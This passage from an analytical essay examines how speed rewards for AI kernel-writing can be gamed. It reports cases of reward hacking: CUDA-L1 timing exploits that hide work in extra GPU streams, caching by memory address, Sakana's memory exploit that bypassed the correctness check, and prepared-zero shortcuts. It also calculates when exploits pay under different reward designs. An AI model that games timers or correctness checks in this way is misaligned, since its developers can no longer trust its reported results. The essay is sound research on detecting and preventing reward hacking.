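*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models use expert advice on kernels, describes a subtler case from Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks. The reference updates a 4096 × 11008 matrix in five rounds, with two large multiplications per round. An expert version does most of the updating on smaller square matrices and needs only four large multiplications in total. Even with the extra work on the small matrices, this reduces the total arithmetic by about a fifth. The reduction is larger if the kernel computes only half of each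 symmetric result.

A safer bound starts from the required inputs and outputs. Any correct program has to read every input that affects the result and write every output, so the memory part of the bound holds for any algorithm. The arithmetic part is less certain, because for most tasks nobody knows the smallest number of operations needed. Even the 0.138 ms for the matrix product assumes the standard method, and Strassen's 1969 algorithm replaces eight half-size multiplications with seven. For that task, a developer would do best to record both 0.03 ms as a firm floor and 0.138 ms as the floor for the standard method.

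The phrase "every input that affects the result" also requires care. SOLAR uses the shapes of the data but ignores their values, and Huang and colleagues warn that it can miss simplifications that the values allow. In the extreme case, the output is always the same, as in the task on which CUDA-L1 reached 120× by returning zeros. Such a task can be solved without reading any inputs, so the ceiling on its speedup is very high.

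### Why real kernels stop short of the bound

The roofline time assumes perfect use of the hardware, which even the best engineers don't achieve. It also leaves out the time it takes to launch the kernel. If a launch takes 5 microseconds and the data take 1 microsecond to move, no kernel can finish in much less than 6. For a reference that takes 10 microseconds, the maximum speedup is then about 1.7×, not the 10× that the roofline time suggests.

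Many KernelBench tasks originally had this problem. Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens ran in microseconds on an H100, so it enlarged their inputs, aiming for running times between 1 and 15 ms. The ReLU task's running time rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. Speedups measured at the old input sizes are therefore weaker evidence about the kernels themselves.

The bound also depends on clock speed. A GPU at 1,500 MHz takes 31% longer to do the same arithmetic than one at 1,965 MHz, so a bound based on the manufacturer's peak figure is too optimistic for a chip that runs slower. Repeated timing can make the bound too pessimistic. If the inputs are still in the GPU's cache from the last run, a legitimate kernel can read them faster than main memory could supply them, and may beat the bound.

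### The baseline changes the apparent headroom

A faster reference program lowers the measured speedup without changing the hardware limit. For example, PyTorch's torch.compile feature can fuse a program's operations automatically. If this cuts the reference's time in the running example from 1.00 ms to 0.40 ms, the speedup ceiling drops from 4× to 1.6×, and the speedup of a kernel that takes 0.36 ms drops from 2.8× to 1.1×.

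Liu and colleagues measured this effect with Dr. Kernel, the model they trained to write kernels, and with two commercial models. The figures are for Level 2 of KernelBench, where each task is a short chain of operations.

| Model | Fast@1, plain PyTorch | Fast@1, torch.compile | Fast@1.2, plain PyTorch | Fast@1.2, torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel (14B) | 49.2% | 23.5% | 25.6% | 1.9% |
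| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 20.5% | 26.7% | 3.0% |

Most of the gains of at least 20% disappear against the stronger baseline. It would be easy to conclude that torch.compile leaves almost nothing to gain, but the hardware bounds point the other way. Huang and colleagues put the average headroom at these levels:

| KernelBench tasks | Over plain PyTorch | Over torch.compile |
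|---|---|---|
| Level 1, single operations | 4.3× | 3.7× |
| Level 2, short chains | 21.6× | 14.3× |
| Level 3, whole networks | 54.6× | 47.7× |

These are the simpler fused bounds, so the true ceilings are lower, perhaps by half or more. Even so, torch.compile is still far from the hardware limit on Level 2. The models lost most of their measured gains because torch.compile had already applied fusion, which is the easiest improvement to find. The speedups that remain are harder to find.

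However, compiling doesn't always give a faster baseline. On single operations, CUDA-L1's median speedup was 1.28× over plain PyTorch and 1.99× over torch.compile, so the compiled version was often slower than plain PyTorch. A developer can avoid an inflated estimate by timing both and using the faster one as the baseline for each task.

### SOL-ExecBench

A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by scoring kernels against the hardware limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, did this at NVIDIA with 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. ("SOL" stands for speed of light, the engineers' name for the limit.) The tasks run on the B200, a newer chip than the H100, and most come with about 16 different input sizes. The harness fixes the clock at 1,500 MHz and clears the cache before every timed run. SOLAR supplies the shortest possible time for each input size, and the score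 is

score = (T_b − T_SOL) ÷ ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

where T_k is the new kernel's time, T_b the time of a baseline and T_SOL the hardware limit. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and an incorrect one scores 0. NVIDIA's agents wrote the baselines by optimizing the PyTorch references, so they are harder to beat than plain PyTorch.

In their first experiments, Lin and colleagues found almost no relation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as the PyTorch reference and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allowed. Their agents' median score was 0.732 against the PyTorch references. Those agents' solutions then became the new baselines, and a kernel that only matches them now scores 0.5, so the 0.732 can't be compared directly with scores on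 today's leaderboard.

The score also doesn't show how much speedup is left. These three invented kernels make the difficulty clear:

| Ceiling over the baseline | Speedup reached | Score | Further speedup possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.2× | 0.67 | 1.25× |
| 4× | 2× | 0.75 | 2× |
| 40× | 10× | 0.93 | 4× |

The kernel with the highest score has the most room to improve. If the baseline is slow enough, the score is close to 1 regardless of the limit. For example, a kernel 30× as fast as its baseline scores at least 0.968. The kernel's time divided by the limit, T_k ÷ T_SOL, is a better estimate of the remaining headroom because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

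### How close the best systems come

On 11 November 2026, CompoundingKernel, the search system that Qu and colleagues built at Amazon, led all three public SOL-ExecBench leaderboards it had entered. The last column below is the speedup at the hardware limit divided by the speedup reached.

| Leaderboard | Mean score | Speedup over the baseline | Speedup at the hardware limit | Further speedup possible |
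|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.823 | 4.04× | about 10× | about 2.5× |
| Fused operations | 0.819 | 3.62× | about 10× | about 2.8× |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 0.910 | 9.19× | about 38× | about 4.1× |

Even the leading system therefore runs at roughly a quarter to two fifths of the speed the bounds allow, and the gap is largest on the leaderboard with the highest score. Some of the gap will never close, because the bounds assume perfect hardware use. But it is too large to support a general claim that the best systems have exhausted the real improvements.

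Individual tasks differ widely. Two of the highest scores that Qu and colleagues discuss, both 0.971, are for a layer that computes with 4-bit numbers and for the central operation of Mamba-2, an alternative to the Transformer. These kernels run 20.7× and 29.8× as fast as their baselines. Speedups that large guarantee a high score almost regardless of the speed limit, so neither score shows that the kernel is close to its limit.

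Qu and colleagues say that plain matrix multiplications and full network layers are the tasks furthest from the limit. On 21 of the 209 tasks across the three leaderboards, the speedup over the baseline is below 1.5×, and the mean score for those 21 is 0.61. Some of them may allow little speedup, like the first kernel in the table of invented examples, because engineers have spent years optimizing matrix multiplication. Two tasks ended up slower than the baseline. For one of them, a reviewer had rejected a faster version that fell back on an existing library, even though it passed every automatic check.

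CompoundingKernel achieved between 73% and 85% of its total rise in score in the first 15% of its running time. It used more than a thousand agents at once, and its typical kernel is about 7,000 lines long. A policy in training gets far less time per task, so its gains will usually flatten out well before the hardware limit.

More ordinary set-ups leave much more of the possible speedup unused. *Warpline* (2026) describes a tool that gives agents detailed measurements of where a kernel spends its time. There, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on ten SOL-ExecBench tasks with a fixed budget. The three versions tested reached between 14.5% and 18.1% of the speed at the hardware limit, so a further speedup of five to seven times may be possible.

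D2K-Bench can help show whether a model has stopped because no speedup is left or because it can't find the next step. Li and colleagues gave models the same 26 tasks with and without written advice on how experts approach them, but never showed them the experts' code. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol together averaged a 1.69× speedup without the advice and 2.49× with it. Without the advice, then, the models stopped well short of speedups they were able to implement.

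## Testing the argument that only degenerate solutions remain

Models often stop well short of speedups they could implement, so it isn't obvious that endless pressure for speed leaves cheating as a policy's only option. If it did, this would be extremal Goodhart, one of four kinds of failure in a widely used classification.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant argued in a 2017 post that the law covers at least four different mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them further. The research institute MIRI announced that work in *New paper*, which uses V for the true goal and U for the proxy. For a speed reward, V is the real speedup and U is the measured one.

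Extremal Goodhart occurs because cases with an extreme value of the proxy U can be very different from the ordinary cases in which people observed the link between U and the goal V. For example, height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 m, needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two types. In "model insufficiency", the proxy is a simplified formula that is accurate only over the range where people checked it, like a straight line fitted to the gentle part of a curve. In a "change in regime", the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

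The relationship between a speed reward and useful speed changes at the legitimate ceiling, the fastest that a legitimate solution can run. There may also be model insufficiency, because running time on the test inputs may predict running time in use well for ordinary kernels but poorly for a kernel tuned to exactly those input sizes.

The other three kinds work differently:

- Regressional Goodhart: if U is V plus noise, choosing the highest U also selects for lucky noise. The fastest of many timings is partly luck.
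- Causal Goodhart: someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. A program that tampers with the timer lowers the measured time while the computation takes as long as before.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with its own goals takes advantage of the proxy, like an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height.

These labels overlap. Tampering with a timer is causal, but Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "cobra effect", in which an agent responds to an incentive by manipulating the metric, and they classify it as adversarial. If the tampering produces a speedup of 1,000×, it also looks extremal.

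The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects that regressional Goodhart hardly seems to be Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure that stays equally informative at the top hasn't collapsed. It adds that the adversarial kind is very broad. That kind is also defined in terms of agents, whereas the others are mostly defined statistically, so it is hard to show that the four kinds don't overlap or that they cover every case. Manheim replied that the paper had already described the adversarial kind as less clear than the rest, and that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

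Later authors also use the terms differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "regressional" for coding agents that are told to "make it fast" and produce fast but unmaintainable code, because the link between speed and quality breaks under hard optimization. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this would be extremal. The label matters less to someone designing a speed reward than whether real gains had run out when the exploit became dominant, since that determines the remedy.

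### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to speed rewards, the argument runs as follows:

1. On any given task, real speedup has an upper limit.
2. Measured speedup has no upper limit.
3. Training keeps favouring programs with higher measured speedup.
4. The policy can write exploits that measure faster than any real solution.
5. Therefore, the policy ends up writing exploits.

The hardware bounds support the first premise for nearly every task, but the limit is usually far above what current models achieve. Liu and colleagues note that current models rarely exceed a 3× speedup on these tasks, while the tighter hardware bounds for short chains of operations allow 10.5× on average. If a policy stops finding real gains before it reaches the limit, a stronger model or a wider search could still find more.

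Strictly speaking, measured speedup does have a limit, because a measured time can't be shorter than the shortest interval the harness would record, which is often about the time it takes to launch a kernel. If that is 5 microseconds, no exploit on a task with a 1.00 ms reference can score above 200×. That is still 50 times the ceiling in the running example, which is more than high enough for the argument to hold. Capping the rewarded speedup sets a much tighter limit. Liu and colleagues give a correct kernel a reward of 1 plus its speedup but count speedup only up to 3, so the reward can't exceed 4. They introduced the cap partly to stop rare timing errors from producing huge rewards.

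Training favours higher scores only among the programs the policy writes, and a run can stall when those programs become too similar. The outcome also depends on the amount of optimization pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect proxy does worse than an uninformed one, unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true goal. But it also proves that much less informative proxies can improve results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

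Models can certainly find exploits. Early in the training of CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues found that 82 of 250 programs exploited a flaw in the timing, for an apparent overall speedup of 18×. However, exploits often appear too early to fit the argument. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a small seven-billion-parameter model often copied or called the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. These programs do the same work as the reference, so their speed was not extreme. According to Baronio and colleagues, the model could rarely write a correct kernel, so the copies were often the only programs in their group to earn any reward. The researchers switched to a stronger model, which cheated less but didn't stop entirely.

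The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that exploits earn more reward than the legitimate programs the policy could write instead. With that premise added, the argument no longer needs its first one. If an exploit scores 100 today and the policy's legitimate kernels score 2, the reward favours the exploit whether legitimate kernels could eventually reach 4× or 400×.

### When an exploit pays

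Suppose an honest kernel passes the tests with probability q and then earns h, while an exploit works with probability p and then earns e. Programs that fail earn nothing. Trying the exploit gives a higher average reward when

p > q × h ÷ e

If honest kernels always pass and earn a reward of 2, and a successful exploit earns 100, the exploit has a higher expected reward than honest kernels if it works more than 2% of the time. Capping the reward at 3 raises that threshold to 67%. With a pass/fail reward and honest kernels that pass 90% of the time, the threshold is 90%.

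This table gives the break-even point for several rewards, assuming that honest kernels always pass and that the exploit measures 100×.

| Reward for a correct program | Honest kernels at 2× | Honest kernels at 4× |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup, no cap | 2% | 4% |
| log₂ speedup, no cap | 15% | 30% |
| Speedup, capped at 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 + speedup, with speedup capped at 3 | 75% | 100% |
| Pass/fail | 100% | 100% |

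The right-hand column is higher wherever it can be, because an exploit has to work more often to beat better honest kernels. If honest kernels sometimes fail, each figure has to be multiplied by their pass rate. At the 6% pass rate typical of early kernel training, an exploit has a higher expected reward than an honest kernel under pass/fail if it works more than 6% of the time. Under the uncapped speed reward with honest kernels at 2×, it needs to work only 0.12% of the time. A policy that can't yet write correct kernels is therefore vulnerable under any of these rewards, which fits the experience with the small model.

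These figures apply to average reward and to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With the division, when a single program scores above or below an otherwise tied group, the size of the gap cancels out. For example, if 15 honest kernels in a group of 16 earn 2 each and the remaining program contains the exploit, that program's advantage is +3.87 if the exploit works and −3.87 if it fails. On average, training therefore reinforces the exploit only if it works more than half the time.

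The division therefore makes a rare exploit much harder to establish. This protection weakens as the exploit becomes more common, because several attempts can then fall in the same group. If eight of the 16 programs try it, the break-even point falls to about 17%, and it approaches 2% in very large groups with the same mix. The protection also weakens when honest kernels are unreliable, because some of them then score as low as a failed exploit. If honest kernels pass only half the time, a lone attempt breaks even at about 20%.

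Under GRPO with the division, a cap at 3 does not discourage a lone exploit attempt while all the honest kernels run at 2×. A working exploit still scores highest in the group, by 1 point instead of 98, and gets the same advantage. The cap starts to help when honest kernels reach 3×, because a working exploit then scores no higher than they do and a failed one still scores lower.

### Exhaustion and early capture

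An exploit can therefore take over in two situations. In exhaustion, the strict extremal case, the policy has made all the legitimate gains and only degenerate programs score higher. In early capture, an exploit scores higher than the policy's current kernels while much legitimate improvement is still possible.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example that can show exhaustion. A model gives one of three answers:

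| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under a KL penalty, a smaller coefficient β means more pressure. At β = 0.04, the best possible policy has mostly replaced mediocre answers with good ones, and average quality has risen from 0.74 to 0.86. The hack becomes more common than the good answer only when β falls below about 0.006, and by then there is almost nothing left to gain from honest answers.

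That order depends on the hack's margin of only 0.02. Suppose instead that the original policy writes one exploit measured at 100× for every million honest kernels at 4×. Under an uncapped speedup reward, the two become equally common at β ≈ 6.9. By then, a 4× kernel has become only 1.3 times as likely relative to a 2× one, so the exploit becomes dominant before the policy has learned much about writing faster kernels. With log₂ speedup, the 4× kernel gains a factor of about 20 over the 2× one before the exploit becomes as common as the 4× kernels. With the speedup reward capped at 4, the exploit never becomes as common, because it earns the same reward as a 4× kernel.

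(This calculation describes the best possible policy under the penalty. A real run might never sample an exploit that rare.)

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how an exploit can spread under a pass/fail reward, without referring to a ceiling. They split the programs that pass into correct ones and "hacks", which pass but don't do the task. The reward can rise while correctness falls. For example, if the pass rate goes from 80% to 84% while hacks grow from 10% to 20% of passing programs, the share of all programs that are correct drops from 72% to 67%.

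They also derive how fast the odds of a hack change relative to those of a correct program. If p is the overall pass rate and q the share of hacks among passing programs, the logarithm of the odds changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (leakage + q × D)

Here D measures how differently the policy's parameters affect hacks and correct programs, and it is never negative. Leakage is positive if the changes that make correct programs more likely than failing ones also favour hacks over correct programs. It can also be negative, in which case it holds hacks back. The q × D term creates a feedback loop, because hacks contribute more to each update as they become more common. But the factor p(1 − p) slows this loop by shrinking to zero as the pass rate approaches 100%, and a speed reward has no such factor. The result assumes a fixed verifier, smooth updates without sampling noise, and tests that never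 reject a correct program.

To tell exhaustion from early capture, a developer needs to know how fast the honest kernels were, and whether they were still improving, when exploits began to spread. The reward curve can't show this. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record of prompts, programs and pass/fail results is the same whether or not the passing programs are correct, so no monitor can identify hacks from that record alone. For kernels, the hardware bound helps somewhat, because a measured time shorter than a sound bound allows is suspicious even if the kernel passed the tests. Developers need hidden tests or inspection to find exploits that stay within the bound.

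Once the exploits have been removed from the record, the remaining programs can be read like this:

| Honest speedups when exploits began to spread | Further search for honest kernels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Finds faster ones | Early capture |
| Flat, well below the ceiling | Finds faster ones | The policy got stuck, and an exploit offered the easiest gain |
| Flat, close to the ceiling | Finds none | Exhaustion |

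A more direct test is to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, fix the flaw and continue training. If legitimate speedups rise, there were still some left to find. If they stay flat, the result is less clear, because the policy may be stuck even though more speedups exist. A search with a stronger model or expert advice can then help decide between the last two rows.

### What theorems about heavy tails add

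Other researchers have studied how proxies in general behave at the extremes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

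It works because KL divergence gives little weight to outcomes that the new policy rarely produces. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 adds more than 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of an error above one million to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10, but with a divergence of only 0.0003. The policy behaves almost exactly as before, except that it very occasionally produces an enormous score.

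Whether speedup is heavy-tailed depends on how often very short times occur, because the measured time is in the denominator. If times close to zero occur with roughly constant density, the chance of a speedup above u falls in proportion to 1/u, which is a heavy-tailed power law. A real harness has a shortest recordable time, so its speedups are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose inputs are finite, and call a reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. Speedups that include timing exploits could easily meet this description. Speedups from legitimate kernels alone don't meet it, because they stop at the ceiling.

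Taking the logarithm of speedup turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which counts as light. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed error, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. This result doesn't apply to log speedup because it assumes that true value is unbounded, and real speedup has a ceiling. It also assumes that error is independent of true value. For kernels the two are closely linked, because honest programs have small errors, while exploits have large errors and little or no value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed errors occur only among mediocre options, and extreme selection then returns the average true value to zero, where it started.

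*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) comes closer to the kernel case by giving the goal an upper limit. It draws the goal uniformly from 0 to 1, adds independent error to get a proxy score, and keeps only the options with the highest scores. With exponential error, stricter selection at first improves the goal and then makes no difference. With power-law error, the goal improves and then falls back to the average it would have with no selection, because at the extremes a high score indicates only a large error.

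*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. In one of its cases, the error has a power-law tail and the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, as with exploits. The true value then falls towards zero, its minimum, as selection gets stricter.

| True value | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection on true value |
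|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to its starting average |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where true value is lowest | Falls towards zero |

Both papers describe what happens when somebody selects from a fixed set of options. This is closer to generating many kernels and keeping the fastest than to training a policy, which neither paper models.

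In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in training. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a small chat model on scores from a reward model, and judged the answers with a stronger reward model. In some runs they raised the training scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged but makes the extremes far larger. In these runs, the training reward generally kept climbing while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

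Designing a speed reward involves a similar choice of scale, since speedup and log speedup also rank kernels identically. The experiment suggests that this choice can matter even under GRPO, but it used chat answers, deliberately distorted rewards, and a second model in place of the true goal.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The stronger model's score then typically rose and levelled off. They prove that this penalty limits how far the reward can rise, provided the reward's tail is lighter than any power law. This condition rules out a raw speedup with a power-law tail. The proof does cover a bounded speedup, but the limit is loose if the bound is very high.

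Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. They also warn that clipping can do harm where true value is itself heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because the agent then ignores huge gains and losses. This is less of a concern for kernels, since a cap at the true ceiling removes no legitimate reward. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) bounds the remaining damage. If rewards can't exceed C in size, and the verifier's outcomes differ from the true ones by a KL divergence of at most ε, the average reward overstates its true value by at most C√(2ε). For ε = 0.01, that is about 14 if C is 100 and 0.42 if C is 3. In practice, ε grows as the policy writes more exploits, which weakens the guarantee.

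### Does real speedup improve at first?

In the usual picture of Goodhart's law, the goal improves for a while and then declines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest.

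If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, following the proxy from inside the solid improves both at first. When the policy reaches a boundary, it can't continue in the same direction and has to move along the boundary, which may reduce the true reward. In the paper's simulations, run in small artificial environments such as grids and trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

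A speed reward fits this framework even though it is a ratio, because a policy's average reward is still a weighted sum over the programs it writes. Whether following the reward initially raises real speedup depends on the angle between the direction that increases reward fastest and the direction that increases true value fastest. Consider a policy that starts by writing three programs equally often: a kernel at 1×, a kernel at 4×, and a useless exploit measured at 100×. Their true values are 1, 4 and 0, and their uncapped speed rewards are 1, 4 and 100. Counting only changes that keep the probabilities adding up to 1, the angle is about 132°. Because this is more than 90°, following the reward lowers the average real speedup from the first step. With a cap at 4, the rewards are 1, 4 and 4, the angle is about 74°, and real speedup rises at first.

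Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. The rule prevented every decline in their simulations, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. It requires an upper limit on the angle, so a developer would have to know in advance how badly the reward overvalues exploits.

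## Checking what models trained for speed have exploited

Several published training runs contain enough detail to tell whether exploits spread through exhaustion or early capture. This section compares them with searches that look for fast kernels without training a model, and with a model trained on a pass/fail reward.

### CUDA-L1's timing exploit

CUDA-L1 is one of the best-documented cases. Li and colleagues used the measured speedup as the reward and trained the model with GRPO. Each prompt also showed the model earlier programs for the same task with their scores, so it could compare them before writing a new one. A program's output had to match the reference on 1,000 random inputs, compared with five in KernelBench.

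Some of the generated programs exploited the way KernelBench measured running time. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and work in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's harness timed only the main stream and stopped when that stream finished. These programs created extra streams and put their work there, so the timing ended while the computation was still running.

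Li and colleagues found this trick in 82 of 250 programs (32.8%). It produced an apparent overall speedup of 18×, although the computation was no faster. If 18× is the average over all 250 programs, and the other 168 averaged between 1× and 3×, the 82 exploits must have averaged about 50×. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem, so the researchers changed the harness to wait for every stream.

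They describe two more exploits but don't say how common either was. Some programs did less computation than the task required by lowering settings such as the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Others stored each output under the memory address of its input. When a new input had the same address as an earlier one, the program returned the stored output instead of computing a new one.

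This caching should fail the correctness test, because the new input contains different numbers. But the harness tolerates small differences, and in a few cases the old output was close enough to pass. That can only happen if the task's output barely changes between inputs, so the exploit depended on a flaw in the task as well as a loose tolerance in the test.

### The same exploits without training

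Models also write programs with extra streams when nobody trains them for speed. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, used existing models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini to search for fast programs on KernelBench (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). Most models made 300 attempts per task, and the search favoured faster attempts as starting points for new ones. METR discarded 17 solutions with extra streams because it could not time them properly. Some of these may have used streams legitimately, to do useful work in parallel, but a search that ranks programs by measured time favours them either way.

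METR also removed one result that was far too fast to be real. It believes the kernel allocated a block of memory, left it unfilled, and happened to get the block where the reference had just written the correct answer. Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels like this, which do nothing and leave the harness to read the reference's answer, among the common exploits on KernelBench.

The most public case also involved memory. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it claimed could make code run 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. The system used evolutionary search, in which language models write variants of a kernel and the best variants go into later prompts as examples. Sakana did not train these models with a speed reward. The system ran on existing models such as DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, according to Import AI (2025),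 a newsletter on AI research.

Some of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels were invalid. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana said that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, tightened its evaluation harness and promised to revise the paper.

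Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their improved search, which involved no training, averaged a 3.13× speedup on the 200 KernelBench tasks in Levels 1 and 2, well above the results reported for Kevin. When they excluded tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49×, so the search had gained more from the benchmark's flaws than from real optimization.

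The size of the fall slightly overstates the cheating. Of the 88 flawed tasks on the list, 62 are there only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference program inefficient. The other 26 failed a numerical check, for example because the output was always close to zero or hardly depended on the input. A slow reference program makes a large speedup easy, but the speedup can still be real, as when CUDA-L1 made the diagonal matrix task run 64× as fast.

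Later researchers have had to filter Sakana's published archive of about 30,000 kernels before using it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own agents with the archive on 59 tasks. For each task, it reviewed the kernels marked as correct in order of speed, beginning with the fastest, where exploits are most likely. It rejected a kernel if the review found gaming or only PyTorch calls, and stopped when one passed or none remained.

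Lange and colleagues also found a milder problem when they optimized kernels for one input size and timed them on others. Kernels for layer normalization and for a small linear layer lost performance on the new sizes, while those for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept their advantage. A kernel tuned to one size really is faster on the test, but it may not help a user whose inputs have a different size.

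An exploit can begin as an ordinary bug. In January 2026, an agent's kernel appeared to run 104× as fast as its reference, and the startup Wafer traced the result to a memory error. The kernel used more of the chip's small, fast shared memory than it was allowed, and read whatever lay beyond the limit. Version 6.4 of ROCm, AMD's software for running GPU programs, let it run, but version 7 rejects such kernels. Nothing suggests the agent did this deliberately, but a speed reward would still have reinforced the kernel.

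### The 120× program that returns zeros

CUDA-L1's highest reported speedup, 120×, is on a task named Conv3d_GroupNorm_Min_Clamp_Dropout. (Li and colleagues give another task's number in their discussion, but the shortcut they explain fits this name.) The reference performs a three-dimensional convolution, a standard step in networks that process video or medical scans, and normalizes the result. It then applies three more operations:

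1. The "min" step replaces every value above 0 with 0.
2. The "clamp" step forces every value into the range from 0 to 1, so anything below 0 becomes 0.
3. The "dropout" step sets some values to 0 at random.

For example, the first step turns −1.2, 0.3 and 2.0 into −1.2, 0 and 0, and the second turns them all into 0. The output is zero for every input, so the convolution has no effect on it.

CUDA-L1's program checks whether the limit in the "min" step is 0. If so, it skips the whole computation and returns zeros. It also contains three smaller changes: it prepares blocks of zeros in advance, it recognizes the usual input shapes so that it can return such a block immediately, and it reads the task's settings only once. Li and colleagues measured all 16 combinations of the four changes, including these:

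| Changes included | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Any of the three smaller changes, without the shortcut | 1.0× |
| Shortcut only | 29.2× |
| Shortcut and settings | 30.2× |
| Shortcut, settings and shape recognition | 32.8× |
| All four, including the prepared zeros | 120.9× |

Li and colleagues present this as a discovery. They argue that most developers would have started by optimizing the convolution, whereas reinforcement learning showed that it was unnecessary. There is a good case for this reading, because the shortcut gives the right answer for every input and the program uses it only after checking the condition that makes it valid. Compilers also remove computations that cannot affect a result, and this is accepted as legitimate optimization.

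Lange and colleagues call very similar programs cheating. One of their examples ran 123.6× as fast as its reference on a task that includes softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions adding up to 1. In this task each list has only one number, so softmax always gives 1, and the kernel passes 1.0 to the remaining steps. Its code still includes the loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result. Lange and colleagues also list a 51× kernel that uses the same idea as CUDA-L1's 64× solution to the diagonal-matrix task.

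Other benchmark builders have tended to blame the tasks. METR removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks in early 2025, including those that reduce to a constant. Zhang and colleagues later removed three whose output is always zero. Lange and colleagues also list the task behind the 120× result as flawed, but only because its reference is inefficient. Their check for outputs close to zero should have caught it too, but the task isn't flagged for that in their list. A developer who relies only on numerical filters could therefore miss a task like this.

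One way to locate the fault is to ask whether the program would still be correct on different inputs. GPT-5.5's ReLU exploit gives a wrong answer if the input contains even one negative number. CUDA-L1's shortcut would still do what the task asks, so a better correctness test would not have changed the result. The solution is degenerate, since nobody needs a fast way to produce these zeros, but the fault is in the task.

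The prepared zeros are harder to defend. The training prompt prohibited caching or reusing earlier results and required the code to execute fully on each run. A program that returns a block it filled in advance arguably breaks that rule. It could also cause errors in real use, because a caller that overwrites the returned block would change what the next call receives. The shortcut alone accounts for a speedup of about 29×, and much of the remaining factor of four depends on the prepared zeros.

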